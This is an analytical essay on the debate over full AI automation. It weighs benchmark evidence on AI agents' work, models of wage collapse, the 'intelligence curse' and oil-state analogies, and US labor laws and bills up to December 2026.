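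Drago and Laine also predicted that vague, context-rich work would take longer to automate, which has held up better than their prediction of seven years. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design evaluations its researchers could use, and staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Faisal notes that Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, whereas every model had been clearly below it a year earlier.

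Work inside the AI companies shows a similar gap. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style estimates with the companies' records of tasks their own employees gave to AI. At 80 percent reliability, the horizon on real work was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The METR-style estimates were 33 and 41 times as long. Critics replied that some of the real tasks may have been impossible and that Anthropic may be well ahead of both companies.

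OpenAI's figures also vary widely by type of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents completed 79 percent of checks on training runs and 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models. Autonomy can also be expensive, as some researchers spent as much as $23,000 a day on coding agents.

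### Whole projects and jobs

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of labor-replacing AI because it uses whole projects that clients might pay for. It includes 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, game development, video and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's.

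The low pass rate of AI agents in 2025 is no longer a reason for complacency. In October 2025 the best agent passed on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 percent, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), about twice the score of Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra.

A 41 percent success rate would still not be enough to replace the freelancers, because somebody has to find out which projects are good. Suppose that checking a project takes a tenth of the time needed to do it and that a person redoes every failure from scratch. The human share of the work is then 0.10 plus 0.59, or 0.69, and output per person rises by only about 45 percent. At a 95 percent success rate, the share falls to 0.15 and output per person rises almost sevenfold. Most of the gain comes at high success rates, so employment could change little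 for a while and then quickly. The index also leaves out projects that require physical labor or interaction with people, which are probably harder to automate.

Epoch AI, the Mechanize founders' former employer, tried six models on its own work, and none met its standard for an employee (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

Better models also help the people who use them. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models and gave them eight hours to make a training program run faster. Those with the newer Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 did in eight. At least on this task, AI is getting better at assisting people as it gets better at working alone, as one would expect when the same models do both.

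Employment figures don't yet show whether AI is mainly replacing workers or assisting them. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that American employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed jobs was 19 percent below that of their peers. *Generative AI* (Banque de France, 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring substantially, and youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure. AI may be replacing beginners while assisting experienced workers, but the Canadian result suggests that at least some of the decline in youth hiring has other causes.

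### What it would take to buy time

The founders concede that delay is possible, so the practical question is how much delay a given effort would cause. When capabilities grow exponentially, a single setback causes little. An intervention that cut autonomous systems' time horizon to a quarter of what it would otherwise have been would set them back two doublings, or a little over seven months at the current pace. Slowing the doubling time from 3.6 months to 7.2 would double the remaining wait. Drago therefore needs a lasting change in where money and talent go, and a few famous defections wouldn't be enough. His chances look better in work whose results are hard to check, where agents are already progressing more slowly without any deliberate effort to slow them.

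Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson argued in *Can We Have Pro-Worker AI?* (2023) that American tax law favors automation because it taxes labor more heavily than investment in equipment and software. They proposed equalizing the rates and funding research into technology that complements workers. If they are right, legislators created some of the economic pressure that Mechanize's founders treat as unavoidable, and can change it. In the cleaning example, the reliable robot was ahead by only 60 cents a room, which a modest tax or subsidy could reverse. The cost of doing so would rise each year as robots got cheaper, and a country that kept paying it would have to worry about competition from countries that didn't.

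In *Steering Technological Progress*, Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz modeled when such steering is worthwhile and found that it helps most where safety nets work badly. In their model, as technology makes labor less valuable, the benefits of steering rise at first, but past a certain point they fall and the best policy shifts toward redistribution.

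## Income and political power after full automation

Both sides expect full automation to push wages down, perhaps below what a person needs to live. They disagree about whether people without wages would still have an income and political power. If people would still have both, there is little reason to delay automation.

### Why wages could collapse

In a competitive market, an employer pays a worker roughly what one more worker adds to output, which economists call the marginal product of labor. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett (2025) reasons that AI able to do every task would act like a huge increase in the number of workers. Companies can make chips for AI workers faster than they can build railroads, and they can't make more land. Each additional worker, human or machine, would then have less to work with and add less.

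A simplified version of his model puts everything that can't grow, such as land, into one fixed input F:

Y = A · L^α · F^(1−α)

Y is output, L is the number of workers of both kinds, A is the level of technology, and α, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly output responds to labor. The wage is the derivative of Y with respect to L:

w = αA(F/L)^(1−α)

If α is 0.7 and L rises a thousandfold while A stays the same, output grows about 126-fold and wages fall to about an eighth of their old level. A would have to rise about eightfold to keep wages from falling. If people were the whole workforce at the start, their wages would shrink from 70 percent of all income to 0.07 percent, and nearly everything else would go to the owners of the machines and the land.

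Barnett thinks technology could keep wages up for many years, because AI would also speed up research, but he doubts it could do so forever. Productivity growth of just 1 percent a year would multiply productivity by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. When technology stalls and the number of AI workers keeps rising, wages fall. In an economy of humans alone, starvation would eventually shrink the workforce and bring wages back up to subsistence. With AI, wages can stay below that level, because a machine can keep working for the cost of its energy.

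Economists often reply that people will always have a comparative advantage in something, meaning a task for which they give up less other output than a machine would. Barnett accepts this but points out that it guarantees only some gain from trade, which may be too small to buy enough food.

He puts the chance of wages falling below subsistence at about one in three by 2045 and two in three by 2125. These are guesses, in which he has already taken into account laws that protect human jobs and customers who prefer to deal with people.

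### Prosperity without wages

People also live on investments, rent and government payments. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect this income to make most people far richer than they are now. They compare adults' future with what happened to children. Farm families once put children as young as five to work. As machines made families richer, parents stopped sending their children to work, and governments built schools and outlawed most child labor. Over the past century, rich countries have also raised public social spending from less than 10 percent of GDP to between 15 and 35 percent.

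The comparison with children is weak, because children had working parents to support them and governments expected schooling to produce better workers. Pensioners are a better parallel, because most do no paid work, yet they have kept large benefits by voting. But they also have working children, and other voters expect to be old one day.

The founders' other example is Qatar, where migrants make up about 94 percent of the workforce and citizens receive most of the welfare benefits, including minimum pensions of more than $5,700 a month. In their analogy, machines correspond to the migrants and all of humanity to the Qataris.

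They calculate that if GDP rose tenfold and tax revenue rose with it, the United States could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay each adult more than $150,000 per year. The arithmetic works with official figures for 2025, when the country had roughly 270 million adults and federal revenue of about $5.2 trillion. The payments would cost about $40 trillion and tenfold revenue would be $52 trillion, which would leave $12 trillion, more than twice what the federal government collects today.

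The calculation assumes that tax revenue keeps pace with GDP and that the money reaches citizens. More than four-fifths of federal revenue comes from individual income and payroll taxes, which people pay mostly from wages. If wages collapse, Congress will have to tax capital and land instead. The rate needn't be extreme, since $52 trillion is about 17 percent of a $300 trillion economy. The difficulty is political, because owners of capital and land would have a strong reason to resist the tax and could threaten to move their machines abroad.

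Barnett and colleagues reply that the rich have less political power than people think. They write that campaign spending has only small effects on how people vote, and that the rich would have abolished progressive taxes and large welfare programs long ago if they could. They concede that people with almost no capital might starve, but think this risk is small "at least for citizens of high-income democracies", a group that excludes most of the world's people.

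### How the intelligence curse works

Drago and Laine think the founders' trend in social spending depends on people's usefulness as workers. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, describe what could happen when that usefulness ends:

1. AI takes over more of the work, and income that used to go to workers goes to the owners of AI, chips, energy and land.
2. Companies need fewer employees, and governments come to depend on taxing AI companies instead of people's pay.
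3. Schools and safety nets no longer pay for themselves by making people more productive, so governments and companies spend less on them.
4. People without jobs can't strike or threaten to quit, so they have little power to reverse the cuts.

The third step is the most doubtful, because governments already spend a lot on people who will never repay it. Drago and Laine don't consider the outcome certain. They write that cultures and institutions have a lot of inertia, but that incentives tend to outweigh it over the long run.

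They also say that the curse is taking hold when other countries' budgets begin to look like those of Norway, which gets about 30 percent of its revenue from oil, and Saudi Arabia, which gets about 75 percent. By comparison, corporate taxes made up 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. This warning sign would confirm only the second step, since Norway looks after its people very well.

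### The evidence from oil states

Drago and Laine base their prediction on rentier states, which live on income from a resource such as oil instead of taxing their people's work. Some of these states have treated their people much better than others. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries earned slightly more than $8,000 per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and the same autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell from 263 to 109.

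Eibl and Hertog found that autocrats with oil money build welfare states when they fear a revolt. Drago and Laine expect AI surveillance and cheap armed drones to remove that fear. The founders' example of Qatar shows that resource money can reach citizens, but if Eibl and Hertog are right, rulers may lose their reason to share it after automation.

Norway has saved more than $1.7 trillion of its oil income, over $300,000 per person. It was already a stable democracy with an honest civil service when it found the oil. Drago and Laine also cite Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that countries that were already fairly democratic avoided this harm. This finding supports the founders, who are confident mainly about rich democracies. Drago and Laine answer that few countries are as well governed as Norway and that freedom around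 the world has declined for nineteen years in a row.

Some researchers doubt that the resource curse exists. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over long periods, some from as early as 1800, and did not find that growing dependence on oil and minerals made them more authoritarian. Bad government may instead cause dependence on minerals by preventing other industries from growing.

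The resource curse could be stronger with AI than with oil. Oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop their people's skills, and oil states still need human soldiers and officials. Full automation would remove both that reason and that need. But an AI company has to keep ahead of its rivals, and competition may force it to pass much of the gain on to customers through lower prices, which would help people who still had some income.

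### Political power without labor

Drago points out that Barnett ended his January article by warning that people might lose their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution, in which case AGI "may well be negative for human welfare." "Life after work" leaves this warning out. Drago also quotes an older piece in which Barnett argued that people are selfish and that a good society channels their selfishness instead of hoping to change it. Drago thinks a plan that relies on the generosity of whoever owns the machines contradicts that argument.

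The omission is a real weakness in the founders' case, but the charge of inconsistency goes too far, because taxation doesn't depend on owners being generous. Voters acting in their own interest can make selfish owners pay, as they do now, provided that votes still count.

Keller, in *Water Above the Ocean*, largely shares the founders' view that technology shapes society, but it makes Keller worried rather than optimistic. If the way people produce things determines how rulers treat them, citizens who produce nothing should expect to be treated badly. Keller also notes that the founders defend their determinism at length but give the benefits of automation only a paragraph and a half.

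Leicht's *AI & Jobs* takes a position between the two camps, though he reviewed drafts of Drago's work. He argues that welfare states are more than a "thin veneer" over workers' bargaining power, because redistribution kept growing even as armies came to need fewer people. He expects existing institutions to work fairly well for some years after full automation and then to decay. People support welfare partly because they work, face similar risks and can imagine needing help themselves. A small class of owners might keep paying out of habit for a while, then question why they should.

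He thinks the payments could be stopped even if they cost little. The United States cut its foreign aid even though the sums were small and the reported benefits were large. People would also have little leverage as consumers, because if the government stopped the payments, it could leave the money with the owners, who would spend it instead.

Leicht's most important point is that if the decay is slow, it will produce little evidence until people have lost the power to reverse it. This is a good reason for caution, even for someone who thinks the founders are probably right. However, he offers no direct evidence that the decay would happen, and nobody has seen a democracy in which most voters were economically unnecessary.

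### The value and cost of delay

Drago and Laine hope that a longer transition would prevent a sudden shock, as well as allow time for politics and wider ownership. They write in *The Intelligence Curse* that the curse would be much worse if a society noticed and went through full automation within one election cycle. They point to the "shock therapy" of 1990s Russia, a sudden economic transition in which a handful of oligarchs took over the country's resources.

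Keller makes a similar case with the British Empire, arguing that how a country reaches an outcome can matter enormously even if the outcome is inevitable. The United States, Canada, Australia and India would all have become independent sooner or later. Canada and Australia separated from Britain gradually and peacefully, but independence in India displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands.

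Barnett and colleagues reply that delay is misguided because automating research could produce cures that greatly extend the lives of billions of people alive today. A rough calculation illustrates the stakes. About 60 million people die each year. If full automation would prevent half of those deaths, a year's delay would result in 30 million more deaths, or about 0.4 percent of everyone alive. Counting only people alive today, the delay would be worth it if it reduced the chance of an outcome that is as bad for everyone as death by at least 0.4 percentage points. If being poor and powerless is only a tenth as bad as death, the delay would have to reduce the chance of that outcome by about 4 points. Neither side has estimated how much safer a year of delay would make the transition.

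Slowing the replacement of workers need not slow medicine by the same amount, since narrow AI tools can also help find cures. In some jobs, though, saving lives is hard to separate from replacing workers. Keller, who favors caution overall, expects self-driving cars to save millions of lives and says people will die because of the Teamsters' resistance to them. If legislators do nothing during the delay, people lose the cures and gain only a few more years of wages.

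### What Drago and Laine's policies would do

Few of the policies that Drago and Laine propose would slow the replacement of workers.

| Policy | Effect on the pace of replacement | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| Public funding for defensive technology | Little or none | Weakens the case for putting one authority in charge of AI |
| Retraining, including AI tutors | Slows it while people can still learn things that machines do badly | Spreads skills and income |
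| Ban on AI owning assets, serving as executives or sitting on boards | Slows it only at the top of companies | Keeps ownership in human hands, though perhaps very few |
| Anti-corruption laws and campaign finance reform | Little or none | Helps voters outweigh owners |
| Sovereign wealth fund with stakes in automated companies | None | Pays citizens an income that doesn't depend on work |

The reply relies mainly on augmentative technology to delay full automation. Its policy proposals are meant to protect people afterwards, and Mechanize's founders could support some of them. A sovereign wealth fund would give capital to the people the founders themselves consider most at risk, and it would be easier to set up while workers still have bargaining power. Campaign finance reform is more contentious because it would achieve little if the founders are right that donors have little influence.

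### Laws and contracts by December 2026

Most of the new American laws on AI and jobs regulate how employers dismiss people or require them to disclose why. In September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a law that bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or fire workers. A second law requires employers to state in their layoff notices when AI is a substantial cause of mass job losses, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). Employers can follow both laws and still replace their entire staff. The February proposals described in Fisher Phillips' *California bills would require human review of AI firings* included 90 days' notice of AI layoffs, but the signed law instead adds information to notices that employers already had to give.

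Connecticut has also enacted a disclosure law, according to LexisNexis' *AI's impact on workplace remains focus for state legislators*. In June, New York's legislature passed a bill that would make employers report each year on how AI affects hiring, layoffs and hours, according to the National Law Review. These measures could give legislators better evidence about labor replacement, but they don't restrict it.

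A few laws reserve work for people. Bloomberg Government's *Statehouse AI Job-Loss Solutions Range From Punitive to Positive* reports that Illinois allows only licensed therapists to provide therapy, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. The trade publication PYMNTS reports that Illinois also bars community colleges from replacing faculty with AI, that Nevada bans AI in school counseling, and that Long Beach, California, limits self-checkout kiosks. California's September package bars lawyers from handing core work such as drafting briefs to AI, according to *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026).

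Unions have won similar limits in contracts. The dockworkers' contract for US East and Gulf Coast ports, which runs until September 2030, prohibits fully automated equipment. The Writers Guild of America's 2023 contract prevented Hollywood studios from using AI drafts to reduce a writer's credit or pay. Such contracts can delay replacement for several years, but they depend on the union's power to strike, which automation would eventually weaken.

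Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would go much further, outlawing any AI system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set safety rules. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. Cappelletti's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gave the bill little chance of passing when its sponsors introduced it in September, and Congress had not passed it by December. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban.

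The bill is intended for safety, but it would probably delay the automation of office work more than any of the employment laws, because its ban would cover software that could do most office jobs. It would also give one federal agency power over which models companies may build, the kind of centralization Drago and Laine fear. The agency would have to destroy superintelligent systems, not run them, so it would have less power than the national AI project they oppose. The sponsors' summary contains nothing about jobs, incomes or ownership. If a later Congress repealed the ban, workers would have earned wages for longer but would have no new claim to a share of what the machines produce.
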